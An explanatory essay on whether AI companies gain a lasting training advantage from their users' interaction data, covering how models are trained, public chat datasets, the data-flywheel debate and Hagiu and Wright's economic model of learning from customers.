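# Do AI companies gain a training advantage from their users' data?

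## Interaction data, public data and how models are trained

Companies that run AI chatbots and coding assistants record what users type, how the model answers and how users react. This record is called interaction data. A company can use much of it for training, within privacy terms that vary by product, and its rivals cannot get it. A common argument holds that this gives large AI companies an advantage that grows by itself, because more users provide more data, more data makes a better model, and a better model attracts more users. This loop is usually called the data flywheel. Whether it works depends on what interaction data can teach a model that other data cannot. Judging that requires a rough picture of how developers train models and where user conversations could fit in.

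### One conversation and what it leaves behind

Suppose the owner of a small shop asks a coding assistant for a script that adds up monthly sales from a file of orders, and pastes in the file's first twenty lines. The script the model writes crashes, so she pastes back the error message and adds "it breaks when there's no date". The model sends a second version that skips rows without a date. She puts that version in her project, where it remains a month later.

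Her request and the pasted lines make up the prompt, which is everything a user asks or gives the model. The two scripts are the answers. Her complaint is explicit user feedback, like a rating or a thumbs-down. Keeping the second script is implicit feedback, because she never said that it worked and the company has to infer this from what she did. A chatbot in a browser tab can't track the script once she copies it out, whereas an assistant inside her code editor can go on recording whether she keeps the lines. The company also has the time, the model version and her account, which links this conversation to the ones she had last week.

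Users often complain about a response but rarely praise it. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used GPT-4o to classify the user messages in WildChat, a public set of about a million ChatGPT conversations. About 27% of messages opened a conversation, 40% moved on to a new request, and 27% returned to the previous request with feedback, which could be a correction or just an extra detail. Only 1.25% expressed satisfaction. Most satisfied users presumably just leave, as do those who give up, so silence is hard to interpret.

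### The stages of training

A new model first goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large amount of text. Commercial developers mostly don't publish the details. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, published everything for its Olmo 3 models, including the data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a pretraining run of up to 5.9 trillion tokens, drawn largely from web crawls and a big collection of academic PDFs. Pretraining and its extensions took about 47 of the 56 days that the larger model needed.

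A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, gives an example from the pretrained version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model supplies George W. Bush, then runs on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and a fragment about plant breeders' rights, much as a scraped web page might.

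At this stage the shop owner's conversation is simply more text to predict. Based on the average lengths reported in the WildChat paper, the whole dataset comes to about two billion tokens, roughly one three-thousandth of Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining text. A service with a hundred million conversations a day of the same average length would match Olmo 3's total in about a month, but around 60% of that text would be the model's own answers. Lambert notes that repeated training on a model's own unfiltered output can narrow what it knows, though he thinks filtering and a mixture of sources largely prevent this. The users' messages are new text, and some of it (the order file, the error message) appears nowhere on the web.

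All training after pretraining is called post-training. It begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer shows the model many requests, each with a good answer. The model learns to predict those answers the same way it learned to predict web pages, and this teaches it to answer requests.

The conversation can contribute a realistic request, with a messy file and an unstated requirement about missing dates, and an example to imitate, the corrected script. A developer can also keep the request and have a different model write a new answer. Ettinger and colleagues did this for the version of Olmo 3 that reasons at length before answering. For the smaller model, they took 83,054 requests from WildChat and had DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, write the answers. These made up under 4% of a mix of 2.27 million examples. The mix for the version that answers directly, which *Alignment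 Pretraining* (2026) reused, included 302,406 examples from WildChat out of about 2.1 million. Ettinger and colleagues also removed some requests, and found that the model behaved better after they cut back on bare greetings and on requests for images that it could not draw.

Answers that a model writes for training are synthetic data, and training one model on the outputs of another is distillation. Lambert judges that synthetic data "has largely won" as a source of example answers, except for some of the hardest reasoning problems, because strong models now write better answers than most people can supply in bulk. If he is right, the answers are the least valuable part of a company's logs, because a rival with access to a strong model can generate its own.

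The next stage works with comparisons. People, and models too, find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. So the developer collects preference pairs: one prompt, two answers, and a mark on the better of the two. The better answer need not be correct, only better than the other. From many such pairs the developer can train a reward model, which gives any answer *a* to a given prompt a score *r(a)*. In the usual set-up, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers answer *a* to answer *b* is

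1 / (1 + e^(r(b) − r(a)))

and training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices in the data. If two answers score the same, the formula gives one half; the further *a* pulls ahead, the closer it gets to one. A shortcut called direct preference optimization skips the reward model and adjusts the language model on the pairs themselves.

The shop owner has judged the first script without meaning to. Her complaint marks it as the worse answer to her original request, and the second script, or a new rewrite that takes the complaint into account, can serve as the better one. Jin and colleagues build their training pairs this way. Companies also ask users directly which answer they prefer. Lambert reproduces a screen on which ChatGPT asked him to choose between two answers, and notes that they were so similar in content that his choice reveals little. Some companies use such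 votes only to compare models, not to train them.

Users are one of several sources of preference pairs. Developers pay professional annotators, and Lambert puts a smaller contract for this work at about $500,000. They can also create pairs without human ratings. For Olmo 3's reasoning version, Ettinger and colleagues gave each prompt to a strong model and a much weaker one from the same Qwen family, and automatically labeled the strong model's answer as the preferred one. They used 200,000 prompts, of which 40,701 came from WildChat.

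A company's logs have an advantage over public datasets at this stage because they contain answers from the company's own models rather than someone else's. Preference pairs seem to work best when they are on-policy, which strictly means that the answers come from the same version of the model that is being trained, and in practice means that they come from a closely related one. Different models make different mistakes, and a model gains most from having its own corrected. The advantage is limited, though, because any developer can run its own model on public prompts and pay people to compare the answers.

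Reinforcement learning is usually the last stage of training. The developer has the model respond to a prompt several times, scores the responses, and trains the model to make the kind of behaviour that scored well more likely. The score can come from a reward model or, for tasks with a checkable result, from a program that checks the answer. Scoring by program has grown quickly since late 2024. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning used about 100,000 prompts in mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, with automatic checks where the task allowed and another model as judge otherwise.

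For this stage, the conversation provides a task and the crash provides a way to check the result, which is to run the script on a file with a missing date and see whether the monthly totals are correct. Developers could instead use the same check for evaluation, meaning to measure models and choose between them. They should not use it for both, because a model trained on a test gets an inflated score on it. Ettinger and colleagues therefore removed post-training examples whose wording overlapped with their tests.

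### The public counterparts

Public data is data that any developer can obtain. Most of it by volume is web text and open code (programs whose source is published), which developers use mainly for pretraining. Public conversations with AI models are scarcer. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) explains that most researchers can't afford to run a chatbot, and that the companies that run them withhold their logs for competitive reasons. Two research groups got around this by paying for the chatbot themselves.

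For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to ChatGPT through a page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. Visitors needed no account, but had to accept terms on the collection and sharing of their conversations, then confirm in a second window that the group could publish them. The release contains the full transcripts with the time, the model, the user's country and state, some browser details and a scrambled form of the IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection). Zheng and colleagues collected LMSYS-Chat-1M from their own free website, where people could try 25 different models. Users consented through the site's terms of use. The site included Chatbot Arena, which shows users two anonymous answers side by side and asks for a vote.

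Companies rarely open their logs to comparison with these sets. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) uses a sample from the log of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, chosen to include many heavy users.

| | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat-1M | Bing Copilot sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | April 2023 to May 2024 | April to August 2023 | April to September 2024 |
| Conversations | 1,039,785 | 1,000,000 | 812,650 |
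| Users | 204,736 IP addresses | 210,479 IP addresses | 11,905 people, by login and cookie |
| Models | GPT-3.5-Turbo (76%), GPT-4 (24%) | 25 models, about half of it Vicuna-13B | Bing Copilot |
| Average prompt | 296 tokens | 70 tokens | not published |

Public chat datasets differ from company logs most in their users. Free pages for trying out chatbots attract people who already like chatbots, as both groups of researchers warn. Hicke and Tomlinson measured the difference between WildChat and Copilot. Among people active on ten days or fewer, creative writing made up 21.6% of conversations in WildChat and 3.5% in Copilot; for programming the figures were 14.5% and 5.1%, and for travel 0.6% and 3.2%. Even WildChat's occasional users ask for the kinds of things that Copilot's heaviest users ask for. The comparison covers only one product, which is tied to a search engine, so another company's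 log might be more or less like WildChat. People who have just agreed to publication are probably also less candid, since they have good reason not to paste in something like a shop's order file.

The age of a chat dataset matters because users' requests change. In the Copilot log, simple factual look-ups fell from 62.4% of requests to 49.2% within six months, mainly because new users had different habits. WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M date from 2023 and early 2024, when models were much weaker and people had little reason to give them a day's work. An extended release, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025, but Hicke and Tomlinson excluded everything from September 2024 onwards because so many of the later prompts were automated and nearly identical.

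Public datasets also leave out detail. They show only roughly how one user's requests develop, because a hashed IP address changes with the network and several people may share one. WildChat could include the complaint about the missing date, but not the month during which the script stayed in the project, because the transcript ends when the user stops typing. LMSYS-Chat-1M was also released without its users' votes, although the same platform had collected around 240,000 of them by January 2024, according to *Chatbot Arena* (2024).

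### Marginal value

So a company's logs are bigger, newer, more detailed and closer to ordinary use than any public data, and they are largely exclusive data, which the company may train on and its rivals cannot obtain. Whether they make its model better than a rival's depends on their marginal value, which is how much a model improves when a given amount of one kind of data is added and all else stays the same. The shop owner's conversation is exclusive, but its lesson, that real files have gaps and a script should cope with them, is also in thousands of programming tutorials.

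Ettinger and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a base mix of 100,000 reasoning examples, then repeated the training several times, each time adding up to 100,000 examples of one other kind. On AlpacaEval, which tests answers to general instructions, the base mix scored 19.0. Adding WildChat requests, together with a smaller set written by volunteers, raised this to 38.5, the best result of any addition. Instruction-following exercises for invented personas raised it to 34.2, and safety examples, which have no obvious connection to the test, raised it to 33.0. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from adding any ordinary requests to the reasoning problems. If the mix already included the other two kinds, WildChat might add as little as four or five points, or quite a bit more if the kinds complement one another. The experiment didn't measure this, because it added each kind separately.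 On one of the two coding tests, the WildChat addition lowered the score from 35.4 to 28.7. Another model wrote the answers in Olmo 3's WildChat examples, so these results reflect the value of users' requests but not of their reactions to answers.

Likewise, additional users help only if they bring requests that earlier users never made. A model may learn something from the first complaint about missing dates, but it will not learn more from the ten-thousandth.

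The value of exclusive human judgements is least clear for preference data. Lambert reports that in academic work synthetic preference pairs do about as well as human ones, yet the leading labs still treat their human preference data as a competitive moat. The academic results and the labs' view could both be right. Academic groups mostly train models weaker than the best available, so they can use a stronger model to judge responses. A lab that already has the best model can't do this, so people's reactions may be much more valuable to it.

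## The two main answers and where they part

Labs that guard their users' preferences as a trade secret must believe the data is valuable, but valuable data may not keep a company ahead for long. A former OpenAI engineer, many investors and some competition scholars think that data is, or will soon become, what investors call a moat, an advantage that keeps rivals out. Other scholars and investors think that leads in AI erode no matter what data the leader holds.

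Both sides tend to say "data" without specifying which kind. They may mean posts and videos on a company's other products, datasets it buys, or interaction data. Evidence about one kind may not apply to the others, and much of the published argument isn't about interaction data.

### The case for a lasting advantage

In 2026 SpaceX, the rocket company that owns the AI developer xAI, bought Cursor, which makes a popular AI code editor. *The Salience of Data*, from the investor newsletter MBI Deep Dives, quoted a post by a commentator called Jukan on why this could pay off. The argument, which Jukan heard at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, is that Anthropic's Claude Code was the first coding agent to sell at scale, so it gained one of the largest groups of users, and the data from their real programming work started "a flywheel of more users, more data, and a better product". Cursor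 probably has more users and more coding data than OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, so on this view xAI could use that data to overtake OpenAI.

Spelled out, the argument needs five claims to be true:

1. Users bring tasks that public data does not contain.
2. The company can see in its logs where its model fails at those tasks.
3. Training on the logs corrects the failures.
4. The improved model attracts more users.
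5. Rivals cannot see the logs or get hold of anything as good.

Will DePue, a former OpenAI engineer, gives the fullest defence of the claim about tasks. In *A Stargate for Data*, he estimates that there are about 300 trillion tokens of useful public text written by humans, roughly fifty times the length of Olmo 3's pretraining run, and he thinks developers will soon exhaust it. Other knowledge is held in companies, archives and people's heads, and much of it was never written down. He points out that models are usually weakest where the web has little material, and he thinks they would be as good at accounting or legal advice as they are at programming if developers had equally good training data for those fields. An accountant who asks a chatbot to help reconcile two ledgers gives its developer a small piece of this unpublished knowledge.

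However, DePue writes mostly about data that companies pay for, such as licensed archives, scanned books and tasks written by hired experts. He gives consumer products one sentence: "Data flywheels in consumer products will be massive." He estimates that AI developers already spend about $7 billion a year with outside data suppliers, and expects total spending to pass $100 billion a year by 2030. This spending shows that data matters to these companies, but it also suggests that their logs don't contain the data they want most, since some of the biggest buyers have hundreds of millions of users.

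The claim about failures is the most specific to interaction data. A company that commissions a dataset can only ask for the cases it has thought of, but its logs also include failures nobody anticipated, like the shop owner's missing dates. The economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright give the example of Grammarly, a writing assistant whose maker can learn from users' corrections to make better suggestions to everybody. Manne and Auer (2024), in *From Data Myths to Data Reality*, quote this example as the best case for a view they reject. It's a favourable example because Grammarly users accept or change a particular suggestion on the spot, while chatbot users' reactions are usually much harder to interpret.

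To support the claim that training corrects the failures, investors like to cite James Betker's *The “it” in AI models is the dataset* (2023). Betker had spent nearly a year at OpenAI training models that generate images and other content. He noticed that models of quite different designs, trained on the same dataset for long enough, ended up behaving almost identically. Two image generators with different architectures, for example, would produce the same images. He concluded that a model's behaviour is "determined by your dataset, nothing else", and not by its design or training settings.

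MBI Deep Dives presents Betker's post as an early statement of the view that data will set AI companies apart in the long run. The post's point is narrower, and it does not discuss users, logs or competition. If Betker is right, a company that trains on data nobody else has will get a model that behaves differently, but how much it differs, and whether it is better, depends on how much the exclusive data adds to the enormous amount that all the companies share. Sceptics can also use his observation, because it implies that two companies with nearly the same data will get nearly the same model, however clever their engineers.

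DePue thinks the leading models have felt so alike because their developers trained them on much the same internet data, and he expects them to diverge as each lab builds its own collection. "Data is going to be a major moat," he writes. As evidence, he says OpenAI has pulled ahead in mathematics and Anthropic in cybersecurity, which he attributes to deliberate data collection, specially built training tasks and dedicated research teams. These examples support the idea that exclusive data can give a company an edge, but neither involves users' conversations.

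Supporters of the flywheel argue least for the claim that a better model attracts more users, perhaps because it seems obvious. But quality is only one reason to choose a product. In *SpaceX x Cursor*, an analyst's note for the market-data firm PitchBook, Granda (2026) attributes Cursor's popularity to its interface and to customers' freedom to use whichever company's model they liked. He warns that steering them towards xAI's Grok models could drive them away. In that case, the purchase of Cursor would reduce the flow of data that justified it on the flywheel view.

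MBI Deep Dives dates Claude Code's breakthrough with customers to December 2025, so the loop had also been running at full strength for less than a year when the newsletter appeared. Codex was already gaining ground. The newsletter considers data the most likely source of a lasting difference between AI companies, since they can all get similar chips and hire from the same pool of people. But it leaves open whether rivals still have time to respond and who will end up with the best data.

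The best account of the claim that rivals can't get the logs is *Layered Data, Layered Power* (2026), by Courtney Radsch of the Open Markets Institute, a group that campaigns against monopoly. Radsch argues that regulators focus too much on how much data a firm owns, and too little on its control over who may use the data and over the products that generate more of it. She thinks the flywheel entrenches the firms that run AI systems used by the public. Rivals are shut out both because contracts forbid them to use the data and because all of it is generated inside another firm's product.

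Radsch gives examples of rules that work in one direction only. Google trains its models on YouTube videos but has told other companies that doing the same would break YouTube's terms. X, the social network, passed its users' posts to xAI while limiting outsiders' access. She also makes a point that the argument about coding agents leaves out, which is that a firm with many products can use what it learns in one to improve the others. Search queries can help train language models, for example, and the use of office software can refine an assistant. Google has 15 products with more than 500 million users each, and a startup with one good chatbot has nothing comparable. Her paper is a framework for regulators, illustrated with cases, and doesn't try to measure how much these feedback loops improve a model. Most of her cases concern posts, videos and searches.

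The Cursor purchase shows how hard it is to infer the value of data from what companies do. According to the news site Semafor, Cursor's "vast swaths of data" would make SpaceX a serious competitor to Anthropic and OpenAI. The research firm Sacra, in *Why SpaceX bought Cursor*, likewise says xAI needed developers' edits and completions. Granda thinks SpaceX is paying for Cursor's "model, data flywheel, and distribution", where distribution means an established route to customers. The investor Tomasz Tunguz described a simpler exchange, in which Cursor contributed its customers and xAI its computing power. When Cursor (2026) announced the completed sale in August, it named access to computing power as the benefit. The $60 billion price covered all of this, so it is very weak evidence of what the data alone was worth.

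### The case against

In May 2023, about half a year after ChatGPT's release, the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis published a leaked document from inside Google under the title "We Have No Moat, and Neither Does OpenAI". It predicted that open-source AI would outcompete both companies. Nicolas (2026), in *The moat is moot*, a reply to critics of AI companies' valuations, describes that title as the critics' main line of attack.

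Sceptics have since built a fuller argument that most user data is routine or noisy, that each addition helps less, that other data can do the same job, and that whatever a company learns from its users soon spreads to rivals through the model's answers. The flywheel argument depends on all five of its claims, but the sceptics can be right even if some of their four are false. For example, if good substitutes are cheap enough, it hardly matters whether extra user data brings diminishing returns.

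Their favourite evidence is historical. Google and Meta had far more data than OpenAI when the race to build chatbots began, and Manne and Auer note that Meta arguably had the largest collection of real chats in the world. OpenAI, then little known, beat them both. They add that Google overtook Yahoo, and TikTok grew up alongside Instagram, despite having fewer users and less data. They argue that a company first builds something people want and gets the data afterwards. The rise of Claude Code, as MBI Deep Dives tells it, also fits this pattern, because Anthropic bet on coding before it had much data from programmers.

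This is good evidence that a newcomer can win without a store of data from other products, but much weaker evidence about interaction data. Messages between friends don't show how people react to an assistant's answers, so Meta's archive was a poor substitute for ChatGPT's logs. This evidence also concerns how companies gain a lead, while the flywheel is a theory of how they keep it, so someone who believes in the flywheel can agree that OpenAI and Anthropic got started through good engineering.

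*Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* (Abbott and Marar, 2026) offers more direct evidence. In 2023 OpenAI had most of the market and therefore, presumably, most of the world's interaction data. By November 2024, seventeen labs had models that ranked above the original GPT-4 on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. Most of those labs must have had only a small fraction of OpenAI's users, so a lab did not need OpenAI's logs to match the original GPT-4. But OpenAI had better models of its own by then, and the comparison doesn't show whether the logs helped it build them.

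xAI is another awkward case for anyone who thinks that large amounts of user data are enough. Granda observes that its exclusive access to live data from X, together with its huge stock of chips, had not produced models able to compete with the best. But, like Meta's chats, posts on X are not conversations with an AI system.

The point about noise is that having the right data matters more than having a lot of it. Abbott and Marar argue that a face-recognition system for a large American city would learn more from a hundred thousand faces of both sexes and many ethnic backgrounds than from a million faces from a single group. They add that the more specialized the product, the less the number of users matters. Manne and Auer similarly argue that a few well-chosen pictures of a basketball could teach a model more than a large number of cluttered ones.

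These examples compare a small good dataset with a large bad one. But a company with billions of conversations can train on only the useful ones, chosen from a much larger pool than its rivals have. Abbott and Marar argue, however, that the cost of cleaning and sorting data rises with its volume and may exceed the benefit past some point. That may be less of a problem now that a model can do much of the sorting.

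Manne and Auer argue that data has diminishing returns and that "having the most data is less important than having enough". They rely on reviews of research into digital businesses, including one by the economist Catherine Tucker, who found little evidence that size brings the data advantages people expect. Most of that research predates chatbots. The venture investor Martin Casado has made the claim about AI specifically, in a podcast quoted in *Why You're Wrong About AI Data*, an essay in the online newsletter From the New World. He said a leader gains less from additional data than a challenger does, so it has to invest a lot more for a reasonable improvement, which he called a "perverse economy of scale".

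DePue seems to hold the opposite view. As models get more capable, he writes, "the value of the marginal dataset goes up, not down". He reasons that a system that can do 99% of a job still needs a person to do the rest. A dataset that supplies the last 1% removes that need, so it may justify a price that would have been absurd earlier. Both claims can be true, because Casado is talking about how much a model improves and DePue about how much money the improvement is worth. Together they would imply that leaders pay more and more for smaller and smaller gains, some of which are well worth the price. The last 1% of a job also contains many of the unusual cases, and a company with many users would see more of those than one with few.

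The sceptics Abbott and Marar list many substitutes for exclusive data, including web text, free and commercial datasets, data brokers, synthetic data, and open models that a newcomer can adapt without paying for its own pretraining. They regard buying data as a cost like any other, since independent labs have raised billions of dollars. They also think engineering can reduce the amount of data a developer needs, and cite the low training costs of the Chinese company DeepSeek. They accept that synthetic data "cannot completely replace real-world data", that it inherits the gaps in the real sample it came from, and that relying on it too heavily can make a model worse.

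This list has two problems. First, access can change. Abbott and Marar write that anyone can collect the public posts on Meta's platforms, while Radsch describes a trend of platforms forbidding such collection. She also treats synthetic data as a further advantage for large firms, since the firms with the best models can generate the best synthetic data. Second, hardly anything on the list resembles interaction data. Web text, licensed archives and open models don't record somebody rejecting an answer and explaining why. Paid raters and the public conversation sets come closest, and the sceptics' case depends on those being sufficient or on users' reactions not being needed.

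From the New World is the main source of the argument that what one AI company learns spreads to others. The original ChatGPT owed its friendly, helpful manner to human feedback, which in 2022 looked like a lasting advantage. Within a couple of years, every large lab's assistant had the same manner. Competitors could train on ChatGPT's answers on purpose, through distillation, or by accident, because users posted so many of them on the web. Facebook's existing network makes it harder to copy, but the assistant's style, in the essay's words, "became easier to copy, not harder". The essay predicts the same for startups that learn how to automate some obscure business process, since the second company to do so can study what the first one made.

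A friendly manner is among the easiest things to copy, because it shows in every answer. It is harder to copy how a coding agent recovers from a rare error midway through a long task, which it may have learned from its users, because a competitor would have to trigger the error to see the recovery. Copying also takes time. The essay's author concedes that strict contracts or patents could protect such gains, but thinks that a company that needs a new legal device is far from having a natural monopoly.

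Part of the apparent disagreement is about words. Abbott and Marar count an entry cost as a "barrier to entry" only if it leaves consumers worse off than they would be under a policy meant to remove it. Manne and Auer object that if data is a barrier because it improves the product, then any improvement is a barrier, and so is competition itself. Both papers mostly address whether governments should step in, and they set out to show that large firms have no "unassailable" or "decisive" advantage. A company could gain a real training advantage from its users' data, and keep it for years, without meeting these standards. Manne and Auer grant that data "may often confer marginal benefits".

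### Who gains from which answer

AI companies have reasons to give both answers, depending on the audience. Describing a data flywheel to investors makes today's losses look like an investment in a permanent lead. With competition authorities and customers worried about privacy, companies benefit from saying that the data doesn't matter very much. From the New World estimates that hundreds or even thousands of startups now tell their investors that data is their moat. Cursor had a reason to leave the data out when it explained its own sale, because its customers are programmers and many of them would rather not read that their work was part of the price. The omission is therefore weaker evidence than it might seem, even though a seller could be expected to boast about its data.

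Investors and analysts have money or reputations that depend on particular companies. MBI Deep Dives publishes its author's portfolio so that readers can allow for this. DePue recommends investing in businesses that sell training data, which follows from his argument but also gives him a public position to defend. Casado invests in startups, which are mostly the challengers in his account. Tom Chavez, a co-founder of the startup studio super{set}, takes the flywheel seriously from the customers' side. In *Big AI doesn’t care about your data anymore*, Chavez (2026) warns businesses that AI companies are now taking "how you think", and compares the danger to the one media companies ignored when they handed over their online advertising space two decades ago. He makes his living from new technology companies, some of which would benefit if businesses kept their know-how away from the big labs.

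The scholars' positions closely match their institutions' leanings. Abbott and Marar work at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, and Manne and Auer published their paper through the International Center for Law & Economics, which is usually wary of new competition rules. Both papers conclude that regulators should hold back. Radsch runs the Open Markets Institute's journalism centre, and the more data matters, the stronger the case for breaking up large firms and making them pay publishers. These affiliations don't make anyone wrong, but they do mean that who holds a view is poor evidence of whether it is true, so each claim has to be checked separately.

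Betker's post differs somewhat from the other sources. He was working at OpenAI, but he was reporting something he had noticed while training models, and it hardly flatters a company known for its model designs. Others have also stretched its meaning further than that of any other source.

### Where they part

Almost everyone in this dispute thinks user data has some value, and few think it guarantees that a company will beat its competitors. The two sides disagree on five factual questions.

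- How much of the data may a company use? Radsch describes companies quietly rewriting their terms so that training on users' data is the default, especially in free products. One reader of DePue's essay replied that most large businesses with valuable know-how will insist that an AI company store none of their data, and will change supplier if they suspect cheating. If so, the logs that a company may train on will contain plenty of homework and holiday plans but not much of the expert work that DePue cares about.
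- What do prompts add? The flywheel needs users to keep bringing kinds of task that a developer couldn't find in public data or invent. A sceptic can reply that people's requests are repetitive, and that a million public conversations already cover most of them.
- What do reactions add? A rival can imagine or buy a realistic request more easily than it can reproduce the annoyance of the person who made it, who knows what she wanted and can see that she didn't get it. On the other hand, most users never explain themselves, and a strong model may judge answers well enough to make their reactions unnecessary.
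- Do returns hold up as the number of users grows? It isn't enough for more data to help a little. For the loop to keep turning, a company with ten times as many users needs a model that is better by a margin its customers notice, and that margin has to survive at the size the largest companies have already reached. Economists' formal models of data and competition turn largely on this point.
- Are the substitutes good enough, and do they arrive soon enough? Copying a leader's model leaves the copier behind until the copy is finished. For the sceptics a lead of a few months isn't a moat. Nicolas thinks this is the wrong standard, because AI is a race and what counts is "who stays ahead". He grants the critics that any single model soon becomes a cheap commodity. If he is right about the race, user data could be very valuable to a company even though everything it teaches the model becomes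 common property within a year, provided that the next year's users teach it something new.

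## Economic theory of when customer data protects a firm

Economists who model data and competition mostly reject both general answers. They think customer data protects a firm under conditions that can be stated in advance, and that only some products meet them. Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright, who gave the Grammarly example, offer the fullest version of this position. *Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2023) models two firms whose products improve as they serve customers. The 2020 working paper of the same name contains the full derivation.

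### Two firms that learn from their customers

The model has an incumbent and an entrant, which compete for the same customers period after period with no end date. It costs both firms the same to serve a customer. Customers all want the same thing, so whichever firm makes the better offer in a period gets every one of them. A firm's product is worth this much to a customer:

s + f(N)

Here s is the product's value without any customer data, and f(N) is the value the firm has added by learning from N periods of customers. The learning function f can have almost any shape, provided it never decreases. Each firm has its own s and f, since one may have better designers or learn more from the same data.

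Both firms set a price in each period and may go below cost. A firm might do so because this period's customers bring data that makes the product more valuable later. To find out how low each firm will go, Hagiu and Wright work backwards. Once both firms have learned all they can, the one with the higher s + f(N) wins every period from then on, and earns the difference on each customer. One period earlier, each firm knows what that prize is worth, so it knows the largest loss it would accept to get closer to it. Repeating this back to the present gives a simple rule. For each firm, calculate

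L = (1 − δ) × [f(N) + δ f(N+1) + δ² f(N+2) + …]

where δ, a number between 0 and 1, is how much a firm values a dollar next period compared with a dollar now. L is an average of what learning would add in each period if the firm won all the customers from now on, with more weight on the near future. The firm with the higher s + L wins now and in every later period.

Suppose the incumbent has finished learning, and its data adds 10 to the value of its product. The entrant has no data, but each period of customers would add 2, up to a limit of 16. The products are otherwise equally good. The entrant needs five periods to catch up. If δ is 0.9, its L is 10.25 and it takes the market, selling at a loss at first. If δ is 0.8, its L is only 6.7 and the incumbent stays ahead. So a firm with less data can win if it has more left to learn and patient investors.

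If both firms learn equally well, though, the one with more data has the higher L until both have nothing left to learn, and the entrant must make up for this with a product that is better in other respects. The model does produce a flywheel, because each win makes the next one easier, but how much it protects the firm with more data depends on the shape of f.

In the basic model, the winner is always the firm that would create the most value over time, with later value discounted by δ. A data lead can still keep out a product that would end up better, as it does in the example when δ is 0.8, but only if the improvement would come too late to be worth the wait. This efficient outcome requires that firms be able to price below cost. Hagiu and Wright point out that if both products had to be free, customers would compare only today's quality, and the entrant in the example would lose no matter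 how patient its investors were. Many people use chatbots for free, and a company can't easily pay them to use its product, though it can offer them a better model or higher usage limits than its rivals do.

Customers may not gain much from this learning. The winning firm only has to match its rival's offer, and as the gap between them widens, the rival becomes less willing to sell at a loss, so the winner can keep more of the benefit.

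The all-or-nothing contest is the economic model's least realistic feature for AI. Many businesses use several companies' AI models at once, so several companies learn from the same customers, and the leader's data advantage grows more slowly than it would if each customer used only one company.

### Learning across users and within a user

The shop owner's complaint about missing dates could improve an assistant in two ways. The company could train its next model on many such complaints, so that the scripts it writes for all users handle gaps better. Hagiu and Wright call this across-user learning, and their standard example is Google Maps, whose traffic predictions improve for all drivers as more of them use it. Or the assistant could remember that her files have gaps, which would improve only her own scripts. This is within-user learning, and a smart thermostat does the same when it adapts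 to one household's habits.

Only across-user learning helps a company win new customers, so only it can drive the data flywheel, in which more users lead to a better product that attracts more users. Within-user learning makes it harder for existing customers to leave, because a customer who switches has to teach a new assistant from scratch, and the longer she has stayed, the more she has to reteach.

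The condition for winning is the same for within-user and across-user learning, but Hagiu and Wright find that the winner earns less from within-user learning. Customers who foresee being locked in demand a lower price at the start. If customers don't think ahead, they get no such discount, and the firm earns as much as it would from across-user learning.

Hagiu (2024), in *Feedback loops and competitive advantage*, a lecture given in Toulouse, discusses customized language models such as ChatGPT Enterprise, which improve as a client's employees use them without the general model learning anything from that use. Such data can help an AI company keep the client but can't improve the product for anyone else. If most skilled professional work reaches AI companies on these terms, they may have very loyal business customers but only a weak feedback loop in which usage data improves the product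 for everyone and attracts more users.

Both kinds of learning differ from network effects, where a product is valuable because other people use it, though people often confuse them. Hagiu's example of network effects is Craigslist, a classified-ads site that took in about $660 million in 2021 with about 50 employees. It has no ratings or reviews and doesn't require an account. A rival with a better site still fails if buyers find no sellers on it. But a chatbot user cares how good the answers are, not how many other people use the chatbot, so a rival with fewer users can compensate by buying data or improving its algorithm.

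Hagiu and Wright add in *Data-enabled learning*, an article for policymakers, that a data advantage takes continual work. They quote Scott Cook, co-founder of the software company Intuit, who said that products with ordinary network effects "get better while I sleep". Conversation logs, by contrast, improve a model only after somebody has cleaned them, chosen the useful ones and trained the model on them.

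Across-user learning can still create a true network effect if customers have a reason to care what others will choose. Hagiu and Wright show that this happens when a product improves while people are still using it, or when people pay once and keep the product for years, because they then benefit from other people's later use. It also happens when a product learns both across users and within each user, even if the product is free and people may switch at any time. A new customer knows that such a product will be hard to leave later, so she has a reason to choose the one she expects others to choose, since it will improve the most. If everyone expects the incumbent to stay popular, it can keep the market even though the entrant would have served them better. Hagiu and Wright think this probably helps Google's search engine, even though people can easily switch to Bing. A chatbot that remembers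 its users, and whose maker also trains on their conversations, learns in the same two ways. However, Hagiu and Wright doubt that many people reason this way, because the improvement happens out of sight, and people who simply pick the better chatbot today don't give the incumbent this protection.

### Conditions for a lasting lead

Hagiu and Wright's *Is knowledge power?*, a plain-language guide to the same research, lists the conditions under which data protects a firm for long. One is that learning from customers must add a lot to the product compared with everything else the firm could improve. A smart TV can record everything its owner watches, but people buy televisions for the picture, so the viewing data adds relatively little.

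For customer data to protect a leading firm, additional data must also still improve its product. Nest made the first smart thermostat, but a thermostat learns a household's preferences quickly, so Nest's head start in data gave it little protection against ecobee and Honeywell.

Customer data protects a firm only if rivals cannot get similar data elsewhere. VAAK, a Tokyo startup that detects shoplifting, trained its software on 100,000 hours of shop surveillance footage, but Hagiu and Wright note that many other startups could get similar footage. Data from related products is a weaker substitute than it looks. Dennis Mortensen founded x.ai (unrelated to Elon Musk's xAI), which made an assistant that arranged meetings by email. When asked whether Google's calendars and mailboxes were a threat, Mortensen replied, "They actually have no data set, as in zero," because no archive of human emails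 shows how people respond to a machine that is negotiating with them. Meta's archive of private chats also didn't show how people respond to a machine.

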